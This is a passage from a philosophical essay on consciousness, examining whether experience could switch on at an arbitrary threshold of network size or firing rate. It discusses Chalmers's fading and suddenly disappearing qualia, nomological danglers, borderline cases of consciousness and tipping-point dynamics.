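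4. Therefore 1 − *S* = e^(−*cS*), which is the same as *S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*).

This equation always has the solution *S* = 0, which is the only one when *c* is 1 or less. Above 1, a second solution gives the size of the giant cluster. It is about 0.02 when *c* is 1.01, about 0.18 when *c* is 1.1, and about 0.80 when *c* is 2. The threshold is 1 because, when we follow links outwards from a unit, each unit we reach leads to about *c* new ones. The trail soon dies out if *c* is less than 1, but can keep growing if *c* is more than 1. The threshold is exact only for an infinitely large network. In a network of a million units, the largest cluster already has something like 10,000 members when *c* is exactly 1.

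A connected cluster is just a group of units joined by links, so it would be odd to ask why links produce clusters. No extra law of nature is needed, and for the same reason the threshold could not have been 0.9 or 3.

A similar derivation for experience would need this sort of connection between experience and wiring. Defining experience as membership of a giant cluster would make the derivation work, but the critics would object that the definition leaves out what they want explained.

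A more promising approach would start from a feature that experience seems to have. A person who watches a fire and hears it crackle has one experience that includes both the sight and the sound. Suppose an experience can be unified in this way only if signals can travel between all the units that contribute to it. Then in a random network, no single experience could involve a sizeable share of the units unless *c* was above 1. The value of this threshold would be derived, but exceeding it would be only a necessary condition, and one that the telephone network presumably meets. The argument also relies on the supposition that unity requires signals to link wiring to experience, and the mathematics does not support that supposition.

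Chalmers does this more carefully. In *Facing Up* he uses "awareness" for roughly what others call access consciousness, the availability of information for controlling behaviour. He proposes a *principle of structural coherence*, on which experience and awareness go together and have matching structures. For example, the colours we see vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system analyses light along three axes. That explains why awareness of colour has three dimensions and, if we accept the principle, why the experience of colour does too.

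Crick and Koch's 40-hertz hypothesis can fit into the same scheme. Chalmers reads it as a suggestion about how information gets into working memory and so becomes available to the rest of the brain. We could read the threshold theory the same way. Suppose physiologists proved that information cannot become widely available in a network that has fewer than a million units or fires below 40 hertz. These figures would then be facts about awareness, explained as well as the number 1 is in the random network. The law about experience would be only that experience accompanies awareness, so it would not need to include the figures.

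This would explain the seemingly arbitrary value but not its link to experience. The same is true of deriving 40 hertz from the time signals take to travel round a loop. Chalmers accepts that the principle of structural coherence is not logically necessary. He also does not think it could be a basic law, because availability for control is too high-level a concept. He expects some simpler law to explain the principle.

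### Numbers and laws that may have no explanation

The fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force, is about 1/137. Physicists know its value to many decimal places, but nobody has derived it. The standard model, physicists' best theory of particles, contains around two dozen numbers that they have to measure rather than derive. A later theory may explain some of them, but at present they are the best candidates for brute numbers in science. A defender of the threshold theory might ask why anyone who accepts 1/137 without an explanation should object to accepting 40 hertz in the same way.

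One difference is that the fine-structure constant helps explain many things, such as the strength of chemical bonds and the fine detail of hydrogen's spectrum. Physicists can measure it in several unrelated ways and check that the answers agree. The figure of 40 hertz would appear in only one law. If it were 38 instead, no other fact would have to be different, so nothing else could be used to check it. Another difference is that 1/137 gives the strength of a force that acts on every charged particle, rather than a threshold below which the law stops applying.

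Still, the constants show that an unexplained law can be respectable. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, his reply to critics of the 1995 paper, Chalmers imagines a Newton who only recorded how long apples take to fall from various heights. The real Newton explained all these correlations with one simple law of gravitation. Some contemporaries complained that he had not explained why there should be such a force. They were right, but his theory was still a good explanation of why apples fall. Chalmers concludes that a good explanation makes the unexplained part as simple as possible, but need not remove it. Newton's law later turned out not to be basic, since Einstein derived it in 1915 as an approximation to his own theory of gravity.

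In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers compares the psychophysical laws he proposes for consciousness to Maxwell's laws of electromagnetism. He writes that nineteenth-century physicists first tried to explain electromagnetism mechanically. When this failed, Maxwell and others began to treat electric charge and electromagnetic forces as basic features of the world, and added new laws about them. Chalmers proposes treating experience as basic in the same way, or else some unknown property that gives rise to it. The new laws would describe how experience depends on physical processes and would leave the laws of physics unchanged.

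Maxwell himself worked with mechanical models of a medium that filled space, and it was mostly later physicists who gave the medium up. More importantly, charges and fields affect how things move, so anyone who left them out would make wrong predictions about how magnets and wires behave. On Chalmers's proposal, however, experience is not needed to predict how anything moves, and he says so when he explains why he does not count it as a physical property. He thinks we have to add experience to our account of the world because each of us knows from our own case that it exists.

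The philosopher Eugene Mills objects that laws of this kind would be only a sophisticated set of correlations. He compares them to explaining that a sheep is black because it belongs to the class of black things. Chalmers replies that the class of black things needs explaining as much as the sheep's colour does, whereas a basic psychophysical law would be far simpler than the facts it explains. He adds that a law that "certain oscillations yield consciousness" would not be good enough, because it is too complex and concerns things on too large a scale.

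This counts against the threshold theory. Chalmers is the best-known defender of unexplained laws of consciousness, but he would not accept a law about a million units firing at 40 hertz as one of them. At most it could be a high-level regularity that follows from something more basic, as the timing of falling apples follows from gravitation.

### Nomological danglers

Feigl appealed to Maxwell before Chalmers did. In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958), he pointed out that Newton's mechanics had proved insufficient for electromagnetism, and that physicists had added new concepts and laws. He thought it conceivable that life and mind would require similar additions. He tentatively guessed that the laws sufficient for lifeless matter would be enough, but he held that philosophers could not settle this by analysing concepts.

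A year later, Smart (1959) replied to the comparison with electromagnetism in *Sensations and Brain Processes*. He agreed that physicists would probably discover new basic laws of unfamiliar kinds, but he expected these laws to relate simple constituents, such as whatever particles physicists then took to be ultimate. He said a basic law about sensations would be unlike anything so far known in science, because it would have to relate a sensation to an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons.

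Smart called sensations that depended on laws of this kind "nomological danglers", a phrase he took from Feigl. "Nomological" means having to do with laws. Ordinary events have many connections to the rest of nature. A flash of lightning, for example, has causes in the cloud and effects on the air, the ground and anyone watching. A dangler is connected to the rest of nature by only one law, and it has no effects. If the threshold theory's law were basic, and the units' firing already accounted for everything the system did, the system's experience would be a dangler.

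A theory could be open to one of two complaints here without the other. The first is that its law is of the wrong kind, because it goes straight from a huge arrangement to a sensation. The second is that the sensation has no effects. In *Moving Forward* Chalmers agrees that it would be inelegant for consciousness to dangle from physical processes as an optional extra. He hopes to avoid this by supposing, much as Eddington did, that experience is what physical things are like in themselves. That might answer the complaint about effects, but the law would still need to be of the right kind.

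### Does a basic law have to be simple?

Smart described his objection as "largely a confession of faith", which is fair, because nothing in the idea of a basic law rules out one that mentions billions of neurons. At the end of the paper he also gave an argument from simplicity. He compared materialism with *epiphenomenalism*, the view that brain processes cause experiences but experiences cause nothing, and held that no experiment could decide between them. Smart thought this was like the dispute between geologists and Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who claimed that God created the earth a few thousand years ago with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could refute Gosse, but we reject his view because it leaves millions of facts, such as the shape of each pterodactyl bone, unexplained. Smart thought that dualism had the same fault, because it requires a large number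 of psychophysical laws that we must take on trust.

Polger, in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of Smart's paper, reports that many philosophers still agree with Smart that such theories do not compete by making different predictions. If so, the choice between them depends heavily on how we count unexplained facts. Gosse must accept one for every fossil. A dualist who thinks, like Broad, that every smell and colour has its own law must also accept a very long list. The comparison with Gosse barely applies to the threshold theory, which has only one law, and it would barely apply to the short list of basic laws that Chalmers hopes for.

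It is also unclear whether materialism leaves fewer facts unexplained than dualism. Chalmers argues that someone who identifies experiences with brain processes still has to accept basic links between the two and merely calls them identities instead of laws. Smart would deny that identities need the sort of explanation that laws do. If he is right, materialism is the simpler view. Otherwise, the two views have about the same number of unexplained links, and materialism is simpler only because it has no extra properties.

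A law can also be called simple in two senses, because it is short to state or because it concerns things with few parts. The threshold theory's law fits into one sentence, but it concerns systems with at least a million units. Smart objects to laws about complicated things, however short the laws are. The best support for his objection comes from the history of science. Feigl mentions Whitehead's suggestion that electrons obey different laws in living organisms than in lifeless matter. If that were true, there would be basic laws that depend on how huge numbers of particles are arranged. Physicists and biologists have since studied the chemistry of living things in great detail and have found no sign of such laws.

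This is good evidence against basic laws that change how particles move when they form part of a brain. It is weaker evidence against psychophysical laws. These are not supposed to change how anything moves, so we would not expect a century of biochemistry to have revealed one even if it existed.

Quantum mechanics may be an exception to Smart's rule. In many textbook versions, a particle's quantum state changes smoothly until someone makes a measurement, then collapses to a definite result. A measurement involves an apparatus with an enormous number of particles, so the collapse rule looks like a basic law about something complicated. Many physicists find this unsatisfactory, and their dissatisfaction resembles Smart's. John Bell argued that a theory's basic formulation shouldn't contain a word like "measurement", and others have looked for versions of quantum mechanics that do without it.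 But the textbook rule works extremely well, so it would have been a mistake to reject it just because it mentioned measurement.

Chalmers also expects basic laws to be simple, citing the record of physics. This is in slight tension with his argument against the optimists, which denies that the success of physical explanation elsewhere is a reason to expect it for consciousness. He nonetheless treats the simplicity of laws elsewhere as a reason to expect simple laws of consciousness. He can reply that the first inference fails because earlier successes all concerned structure and function, and that this reason doesn't apply to the second. But every basic law we know to be simple is also about structure and function, and we have no examples of psychophysical laws to learn from.

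So simplicity seems to be a reasonable preference rather than a requirement. It matters more here than in physics, where an experiment can refute an elegant theory, because Chalmers accepts that rigorous public tests of a theory of consciousness are impossible. If two theories of consciousness fit everything people report about themselves but imply different things about bees, we may have little besides simplicity to choose between them. That is uncomfortable if the only evidence that the laws of consciousness are simple comes from laws about other things.

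### Could a law about organisation or information escape?

Smart's objection also applies to laws about functional organisation rather than neurons. Under such a law, any two systems with the same functional organisation would have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. This is more general than a law about neurons, but a brain's functional organisation still involves billions of parts, so a law that attaches an experience to it is the kind Smart found incredible. Chalmers believes something like this principle is true, but he agrees that organisation is at the wrong level for a basic law.

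Newton's law of gravitation suggests what a better candidate would look like. It applies to galaxies without referring to them, because it gives the force between any two bits of matter, and a rule for adding forces extends it to systems of any size. The threshold theory has no comparable rule, because it assigns no experience to two units, or to a thousand, that could help determine what a million have. To meet Smart's standard, a basic law would have to apply to very simple systems and come with a rule for extending it to brains.

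Chalmers's own candidate in *Facing Up* is a law about information, in roughly the sense Claude Shannon used in his theory of communication. A system carries information if it can be in different states and the differences between them have effects further along. A light switch has two states because its position affects the lamp. Chalmers noticed that differences between a person's experiences seem to match differences in the information the brain processes. He suggests that this is because information, or at least some of it, has both a physical and an experiential aspect. The law would not mention neurons, and it could apply to a system with just two states.

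Whether this satisfies Smart depends on what is basic in physics. A thermostat has very few states that matter to the heating, but it contains trillions of trillions of atoms, so a law that gives it an experience is still a law about a large arrangement of particles. Chalmers mentions the physicist John Wheeler's idea that information is the basic subject matter of physics. If Wheeler was right, a law about information would relate the simplest things there are. If particles are more basic, the law has to specify which large groupings of them count as states of a single thing. A thermometer, for example, can count as having two states or two hundred, depending on how finely we divide the scale. Chalmers's emphasis on differences that have effects narrows the choice, but doesn't obviously leave a single answer for every system. It rules out many of the possible divisions for a thermostat that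 only switches a boiler on and off, because most differences in temperature don't change what it does.

The proposal also makes experience extremely common. Chalmers wonders whether a thermostat might have a very simple experience, and finds this less implausible than most people do. He argues that a basic property would be unlikely to be rare, since mass and charge are found throughout nature. If very simple systems do have experiences, then he, like panpsychists, needs a rule for when these combine into a larger one.

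Chalmers leaves open the possibility that only some kinds of information have an experiential aspect, which could keep experience out of thermostats. The information might have to be sufficiently complex, or available to enough of the system. But then the complaints about the arbitrary value and the sudden switch would return. Chalmers calls his proposal more of an idea than a theory, and it does not yet include any such condition.

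## Could the change of one neuron end experience?

If only systems above some threshold have experience, the loss of one unit or one hertz can end experience in a system at the boundary. Either loss alters what the system does, at least slightly, because a signal goes missing or every signal arrives late. By contrast, if a surgeon replaces one unit with a device that sends the same signals at the same times, only the material changes, and the system does exactly what it would have done anyway.

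The threshold theory doesn't specify a material, so it implies that this replacement doesn't affect experience. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can have experience faces a harder question, because enough replacements would leave no living tissue. Philosophers have discussed sudden switches mostly in connection with such replacements, and only some of their arguments also apply to a lost unit or a slower rate.

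### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers uses replacement to defend his principle that functional organisation fixes experience, provided that we describe the organisation in enough detail to settle how a system would behave. He begins by assuming the opposite, and supposes that a silicon system called Robot has the same organisation as his own brain but no experience at all. There could then be a series of systems between Chalmers and Robot:

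1. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that responds to incoming signals just as the neuron would. Tiny converters turn the chemical and electrical signals around it into digital ones and back again.
2. They replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they need converters only where they meet living cells.
3. They carry on until they have replaced every neuron, and the result is Robot.

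Chalmers imagines himself at a noisy basketball game with a headache, watching players in bright red and yellow. Every system in the series would describe the game in the same words and complain about the same headache. But the first has vivid experiences and the last has none, so experience must either vanish at a single step or fade gradually over many steps.

Chalmers calls the first possibility *suddenly disappearing qualia*, where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience. An experimenter who switched back and forth between one neuron and its replacement chip could turn a whole field of experience on and off. Any particular point for the change, such as when half the neurons are silicon, would be arbitrary. If the experimenter replaced the decisive neuron bit by bit, the change would depend on a few molecules. Chalmers cannot disprove this possibility but finds it very unlikely.

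The blinking may be less strange than it sounds. Mogensen (2025) notes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. If they are right, experience blinks on and off all the time, and we don't notice because we have no experience during the gaps. Chalmers's case against sudden disappearance would then rest on his other objections, that the place where experience disappears would be arbitrary and that the laws governing it would be abrupt.

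The second possibility is *fading qualia*. Chalmers calls a system halfway along the series Joe. Joe might see a tepid pink where Chalmers would see bright red, hear a distant rumble instead of a roar, and feel only a twinge of headache. Joe still insists that the red is bright and the noise deafening, because his organisation is the same as Chalmers's. He is awake, attentive and reasonable, but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks such a person is unlikely to exist, since every conscious and rational being we know of can judge its own experience fairly well.

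Experience does fade in ordinary life, for example when we fall asleep, but then our behaviour and judgement change too. A drowsy person doesn't claim to be wide awake and having intense experiences. Some blind patients, however, sincerely deny that they are blind. Chalmers replies that something has damaged the way these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe's reasoning works as well as Chalmers's own.

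Searle described a more frightening version, in which the patient knows what is happening. As chips replace more of his neurons, he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers argues that this could not happen in his series, because the patient's horror would have to correspond to some process in the brain. The surviving neurons are doing just what they did when he was enjoying the game, and the chips have no spare activity to support the horror.

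If experience neither disappears suddenly nor fades, then Joe's and Robot's experiences are as vivid as Chalmers's. Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility, and accepts that an opponent could believe in fading or sudden disappearance without contradiction.

### Are the basic laws of nature continuous?

In a footnote, Chalmers argues from physics against the sudden disappearance of experience. One quantity depends *continuously* on another if we can make the change in the first as small as we like by making the change in the second small enough. He says that all known basic laws are continuous, and that "there is no way to compound continuity into discontinuity". He grants that a small cause can have a large effect in some systems, but says that a still smaller cause would then have an intermediate effect, so experience would fade rather than disappear suddenly.

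The footnote applies more directly to the threshold theory's 40 hertz than to its million units, because firing rates vary continuously while units come in whole numbers. A jump between 999,999 and 1,000,000 units doesn't violate continuity, since there is no number of units in between. To use the footnote against the number of units, we would have to divide the last step further, perhaps by gradually strengthening the final unit's connections.

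The remark about compounding is correct for any finite number of steps, because applying one continuous law to the result of another always gives a continuous result. It fails for infinitely many. For example, if a number *x* from 0 to 1 is raised to a power *n*, the result varies smoothly with *x* for any given *n*. When *x* is 0.99, the result is about 0.90 for the 10th power and about 0.00004 for the 1,000th. As *n* grows without limit, the result approaches 0 for every *x* below 1 but stays at 1 when *x* is 1, which is a jump. The exact threshold in an infinitely large random network arises in a similar way. A brain is finite, so nothing in it would jump in quite this sense, but a change could be so steep that altering whole neurons one at a time would never produce an intermediate value.

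In the draft paper *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides offers two counterexamples to the footnote. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is high enough. Frequency varies smoothly, but an electron either leaves or stays. The other example is a vase hanging from a rope that someone cuts one fibre at a time. At some point between two cuts, the rope gives way and the vase smashes.

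Neither example refutes the footnote outright. A photon's energy is proportional to its frequency, and the electron uses some of that energy to escape. The energy it has left rises continuously from zero at the threshold frequency. The chance that light will free an electron also rises smoothly from zero. The vase passes through every height on its way down. The rope would even take an hour to fail if the last fibre were in a certain state, although someone who cuts whole fibres is very unlikely to produce that state.

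The photoelectric effect suggests a possibility that Chalmers overlooks. His continuity claim fits the *chance* that an electron will leave, but not the event itself, since an electron either leaves or doesn't. Similarly, a law of consciousness could make the chance of experience fall smoothly from certainty to zero along the series, while each system had either a vivid experience or none. The law would then contain no special step, and there would be no one like Joe. But two physically identical systems could differ in experience by chance, which many people would find harder to accept than an abrupt law.

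Aides also asks why a principle from physics should apply to experience, when Chalmers holds that nobody could predict experience from physics. Chalmers can answer that he is generalising from all the basic laws we know. That gives him some reason to expect continuity, but it is the same weak kind of reason he has for expecting the laws of consciousness to be simple.

### Tipping points

In the most developed reply to the footnote, *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (*Analysis*, 2024), Sebastián and Martínez accept that the underlying laws are continuous. They argue that we often care less about how a system is changing at a given instant than about the state it settles into. A tiny change in conditions can abruptly change that state.

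A standard equation shows how:

d*x*/d*t* = *μ* + *x* − *x*³

Here *x* is the level of activity in a network and *μ* is the support it gets from outside. The left side is the rate at which the activity changes. The activity rests where this rate is zero, which is where *μ* = *x*³ − *x*. A resting state is stable if the activity returns to it after a small push, which happens here when *x* is above about 0.58 or below about −0.58. A negative *x* means that activity is below the middle of the scale. The table shows the stable resting states as the support falls.

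| *μ* | Upper resting state | Lower resting state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | −1.09 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | −1.13 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | −1.15 |
| −0.39 | none | −1.16 |

As *μ* falls, a network that starts in the upper state stays there, with its activity declining gradually, until *μ* reaches about −0.385. The upper state then ends, at an *x* of about 0.58, and the activity drops to about −1.15. Although the equation is continuous, the network never settles between 0.58 and −0.58. Raising *μ* slightly does not bring the activity back, because the lower state lasts until *μ* rises above 0.385. The resistance of anaesthetised animals to waking looks rather similar.

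Sebastián and Martínez apply a similar equation to experience itself. Mogensen gives it as d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵, where *H* is how vivid the experience is and *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons. *L* can be negative, so it must be a rescaled count. The vivid resting state disappears when *L* falls below −0.25. *H* is about 0.71 at that point and then drops to 0, which means no experience. If experience worked like this, people in the replacement series would have either fairly vivid experiences or none, except for a short time in between.

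Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness follows such an equation. He also notes that *H* still passes through every value on its way to zero, and that without further assumptions the equation doesn't determine whether this takes a moment or a month. So someone like Joe would exist for a while.

The equation is most useful when a change alters what the system does. If a network is close to its tipping point, losing one neuron or slowing slightly could make its activity collapse. A theory that tied experience to the activity the network settles into would then explain why one neuron mattered, just as engineers can explain why one more lorry brought down a bridge. The person would also stop answering questions, so experience and report would end together.

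It is much less useful when functional organisation stays fixed. The chips produce exactly the activity the neurons would have, so if the living brain's activity is above its tipping point, Robot's is too. For Robot to get a different result, *L* has to count living neurons but not chips, and *H* has to change without any change in the processing.

When *L* is between −0.25 and 0, the equation has two stable states, one with vivid experience and one with none, and the system's history determines which it is in. At ordinary tipping points, history leaves a physical trace because the network's activity is itself high or low. But here *H* is not a feature of the activity, so two brains with the same mixture of neurons and chips could be physically identical and still differ in experience, only because one began as a living brain and the other as Robot. Anyone who believes that experience supervenes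 on a system's present physical state has to reject this.

### Must there be a last conscious case?

The replacement series resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so it seems a single grain must be a heap. Chalmers denies that he is making this mistake. The paradox ignores the cases in between, whereas he allows for them and argues on separate grounds that they would be unlikely.

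But a case can be in between in two ways. Joe's experience is faint, though he definitely has some. A *borderline case* of experience would be a system that neither definitely has nor definitely lacks any experience, just as a man with thinning hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. If there are borderline cases, the series need not have an exact last conscious system.

Many philosophers think borderline cases of experience are impossible. *The Negative Semantic Argument*, an essay on the Brains blog, defends this view with the example of a patient slipping under an anaesthetic. The patient may be only partly awake, but there is still definitely something it is like to be in that state. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon (2016) compares asking whether someone is conscious to asking whether a light is on. A light can be bright or dim, but if it gives out any light at all,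 it is on. He accepts that it can be vague whether an experience counts as a pain or a tickle, because either way it is definitely an experience.

Simon supports the comparison with an argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Whenever something is a borderline case of a term, some description of it would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. In some company, for example, "five feet ten" shows why a man is a borderline case of "tall".
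2. We can describe a creature's body and behaviour as fully as we like and still conceive of a zombie that fits the description and has no experience. So no such description shows why a creature is a borderline case of having experience.
3. Any description that we could not conceive of a zombie fitting would not describe a borderline case either.
4. Therefore there are no borderline cases of experience.

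The first premise looks doubtful for experience. Nobody can see from a physical description why a waking brain has experience, but we don't conclude that it has none. Similarly, a worm's nervous system may be a borderline case even if we can't see why. Simon would answer that vagueness concerns how we ought to use our words, so competent speakers must be able to detect it. That is plausible for "tall" and "rich", but less clear for "experience", because no speaker understands how the word is connected to the physical facts.

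If Simon is right, the consequences are large. Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argues that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of several familiar theories are false, including the theory that conscious states are identical to brain states. These theories use vague terms like "brain activity", and something with sharp boundaries cannot be identical to something with vague ones.

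Suppose the difference between seeing two shades of red is that 4,000 colour neurons fire in one case and 4,001 in the other. We would need to know exactly which cells count as colour neurons (perhaps a cell needs ten receptors of the right kind, and nine are too few) and whether a cell has fired if its electrical pulse dies out halfway along. Any exact answer seems arbitrary, but if there is always an exact fact about what a person is experiencing, the law of consciousness must include one. On this reasoning, experience depends on something more exact than a count of neurons.

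A property can have an exact boundary that isn't arbitrary. For example, a network is either in one piece or in several, and removing a single link can split it. But in a brain it can be vague whether two neurons are linked, because a synapse may be very weak or still growing, and so it can also be vague whether the network is in one piece.

Philip Goff and Michael Tye draw a more radical conclusion from the claim that experience has sharp boundaries. Goff argued in 2013 that if experience is never vague, and basic laws tie it to large physical arrangements, then a single particle must sometimes determine whether experience occurs. He took this as a reason to favour panpsychism. Tye once held that experience has vague boundaries, but changed his mind in *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), where he proposed that a basic ingredient of consciousness is already present in the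 smallest particles. A review of Tye's book describes the intuition behind their views. It is easy to wonder whether an earthworm is conscious, but hard to make sense of the idea that its consciousness itself, and not only our knowledge of it, could be indeterminate.

### The case for borderline experience

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline Consciousness, When It's Neither Determinately True nor Determinately False*, argues that experience has borderline cases. He rejects the three alternatives as worse: that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems.

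Schwitzgebel's case against the sharp line starts from the features that experience depends on in different theories. In workspace theories, the feature is how widely the brain shares information. In others, it is a capacity for flexible learning or for representing oneself. All of these come in degrees. A snail's nervous system shares some information to coordinate the snail's whole body, but far less than ours does. In a blog post, *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel compares experience to baldness. Most people either are or aren't bald, but baldness depends on how much hair they have, which varies gradually.

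He considers two ways of keeping a sharp line. The first is that experience begins suddenly, the way water freezes or a wooden beam snaps. But many things change together when a beam snaps, such as the noise, the position of the load and how the two ends move. Nobody has found a comparable set of changes that always marks the start of experience. Many things change at once when people wake up, but they already have experiences in dreams. If experience did begin sharply while memory, attention and behaviour changed only gradually, it would seem to make hardly any difference to what we do. Freezing and snapping also take time, so even they have borderline stages.

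The second way is for experience to begin with the smallest possible amount, as a person with one penny has slightly more money than a person with none. Schwitzgebel asks which animal would have only this much. A lizard has fairly good eyesight, so if it has visual experience at all, it presumably sees more than a single grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails. Something simple enough to have so little experience may have to be more like a thermostat.

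He also explains why borderline cases seem inconceivable. People try to conceive of one by asking what it would be like to be in that state. Any answer would describe a definite experience, not a borderline case, so we could not imagine borderline cases this way even if they were common.

This removes an objection, but the positive argument depends on what Schwitzgebel calls mainstream naturalism, the assumption that experience has a basis in ordinary natural processes of the kind scientific theories describe. Someone who believes in separate psychophysical laws, as Chalmers does, can hold that such a law sets an exact threshold within a gradual process. The comparison with baldness is also hard to accept. Once we know how much hair a man has and where it is, there is nothing more to find out, and whether to call him bald is partly up to us. If a worm were a borderline case of feeling pain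 in the same way, someone who knew everything about its nerves would have nothing more to find out about whether it was suffering. Many people cannot believe that, though they may be relying on the same intuition that Schwitzgebel has tried to explain away.

### Can we trust what Joe reports?

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel raises a separate objection to Chalmers's treatment of Joe that doesn't depend on borderline cases. Chalmers is trying to persuade people who suspect that Robot has no experience. Robot claims to see bright red, just as Chalmers does. People who trusted Robot's claims wouldn't need the argument, so the people Chalmers is trying to persuade must already doubt that such claims are reliable when they come from silicon.

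Yet to reject fading, they have to trust Joe. Some systems near the end of the series differ from Robot by a single neuron, and it would be strange to trust them completely and Robot not at all. We could start from Chalmers and extend our trust along the series, or start from Robot and extend our distrust back. Schwitzgebel sees no basis in the argument for deciding how far to go in either direction.

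Schwitzgebel adds a simple model of how Joe might be wrong about his own experience. Suppose a part of the brain forms judgements about experience by sending queries to other parts, including a query to the visual cortex about whether there is an experience of red. If the surgeons have replaced only the visual cortex, the chips will send back the signal that neurons would have sent during an experience of red. The judging part will then report an experience of red whether or not there is one. Schwitzgebel doesn't think introspection is this simple, but a more complicated process would still receive the same signals.

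Chalmers could reply that Joe, unlike Robot, is conscious, and that every conscious, rational being we know of is roughly right about its own experience. But all those beings have brains made entirely of living cells, and whether the pattern holds for a half-silicon brain is close to the question the argument was supposed to settle. Mogensen reports a related complaint by Ned Block, who thinks something is wrong with Joe because the processes he uses to judge his experience are misfiring. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because his organisation is the same as a healthy person's, and Block objects that this assumes organisation is all that matters.

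Schwitzgebel agrees with Chalmers that silicon systems could be conscious, but for a different reason. Many intelligent species with very different bodies probably exist in the universe, and he thinks it unlikely that humans happen to be among the few made of the right material.

### Bronze, gold and faint pencil

Mogensen defends the view that the material matters by denying both of Chalmers's outcomes. He starts from a biological theory on which a vivid experience of the game is identical to a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it gradually becomes less clear that the thing with the pattern is a brain.

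Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. In the same way, he holds, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but it remains definitely false that he has any other. So Joe is a borderline case of having any experience, rather than someone who has a faint pink experience and mistakes it for bright red.

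Whether this also avoids a sudden disappearance depends on what vagueness is. On one family of theories, a statement about a borderline case is neither true nor false, so we cannot truly say of any particular step that the system had the experience before it and not after. Some of these theories also allow degrees of truth, so "this system has the experience" becomes slightly less true with each replacement.

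*Epistemicists* about vagueness think instead that every vague word has an exact boundary, which we cannot discover. So one grain does make the difference between a heap and something else, and the change of one neuron does end Joe's experience. Mogensen argues that even this would not be mysterious. If someone repeatedly writes a sentence about bright yellow socks, pressing less hard each time, the writing gets fainter, but the last legible line still describes the socks as just as bright. When the writing becomes illegible, the whole description is lost at once. An experience could likewise keep its vivid content until whatever carries that content fails.

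The comparison shows how a gradual decline in one thing can abruptly end another. It is less convincing about experience, because a sentence describes bright socks only to someone who can read it, and readers partly decide what counts as legible. Joe's headache presumably either hurts or doesn't, even if no one interprets his brain.

Mogensen's account also depends on *neural holism*, the assumption that activity that encodes sound gives rise to an experience of sound only as part of a pattern that spans the brain. Without this assumption, if the surgeons replaced all the neurons that encode vision before touching any others, we might expect Joe to hear the crowd normally but see nothing, while insisting that he can see. Chalmers finds this sort of massive error incredible. Under neural holism, Joe either has the whole original experience, including the sights, or has none, or is a borderline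 case of having it.

This is a lot to assume. On Lamme's theory, for example, feedback within the visual areas could produce visual experience without help from the rest of the brain. Mogensen replies that such local theories create a different problem for Chalmers, because they cast doubt on his assumption that we can generally tell what we are experiencing. He may be right, but then his argument against Chalmers relies on Schwitzgebel's objection, or something close to it, instead of holism.

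Defeating Chalmers's argument would not show that material matters. A commenter on Mogensen's paper *How to resist the fading qualia argument* at the Effective Altruism Forum points to a coincidence. A brain and a functional copy of it would form the same beliefs about their own experience, for the same functional reasons. If only the brain had experience, its beliefs would be true, but the same processes would have produced them even without experience. It would then seem to be luck that we are right about having experiences.

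### Where this leaves the threshold

A supporter of the threshold theory could soften it by allowing borderline cases, so that experience requires *about* a million units firing at *roughly* 40 hertz. Systems with far fewer units would definitely have no experience, systems with far more would definitely have it, and for those in between there might be no fact of the matter. Changing one unit would not end experience, so the objection about a sudden switch would no longer apply.

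A blurred boundary would still leave the arbitrary value unexplained. We could ask why the blur lies around a million and not around a thousand or a billion. Nobody asks this about baldness, because the location of its boundary reflects how people use the word. If the boundary of experience also reflected how people use a word, its location would need no further explanation, but whether a creature near the boundary feels anything would depend partly on our choice of words. People who think that is absurd must look for something in nature that explains where the blur lies.

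Those who insist on a sharp boundary have more to explain, because their law must specify what counts as a unit, what counts as a connection and over what period to measure the firing rate, all to the precision of a single molecule. In a passage Mogensen quotes, Chalmers remarked that it seems odd for a system with *n* elements to be incapable of consciousness when one with *n* + 1 could have it. That doesn't prove such a law is false. The boundary would seem less odd if there were a tipping point at which adding one element changed how the whole system behaves. We could then reasonably expect a large change in experience as well, if we already had some reason to connect experience with that behaviour.

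## Can functionalists say why the right organisation is enough?

A tipping point could explain why one unit matters, but only to someone who already has a reason to connect experience with what a system does. Functionalists think they have such a reason, but they disagree about what it is. Some define experience by what it does, so explaining what it does leaves nothing else to explain. Others say that experience is a functional state, and that it makes no sense to ask why a thing is itself. Illusionists deny that anything extra switches on or off. Chalmers accepts that organisation gives rise to experience by a law of nature, and that the link has no further explanation.

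### Does "pain" just mean whatever plays a certain role?

In the 1960s the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis started from the meanings of ordinary words. They held that a state counts as pain because of its typical causes and effects. Injury brings it on, and it makes people wince, attend to the injured place and want relief. This view is *analytic functionalism*, because it treats the link between pain and its role as part of what "pain" means. Ned Block sets out Lewis's reasoning in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*. Applied to pain, it goes like this:

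1. Pain is the state that plays the pain role. We can know this by thinking about what the word means.
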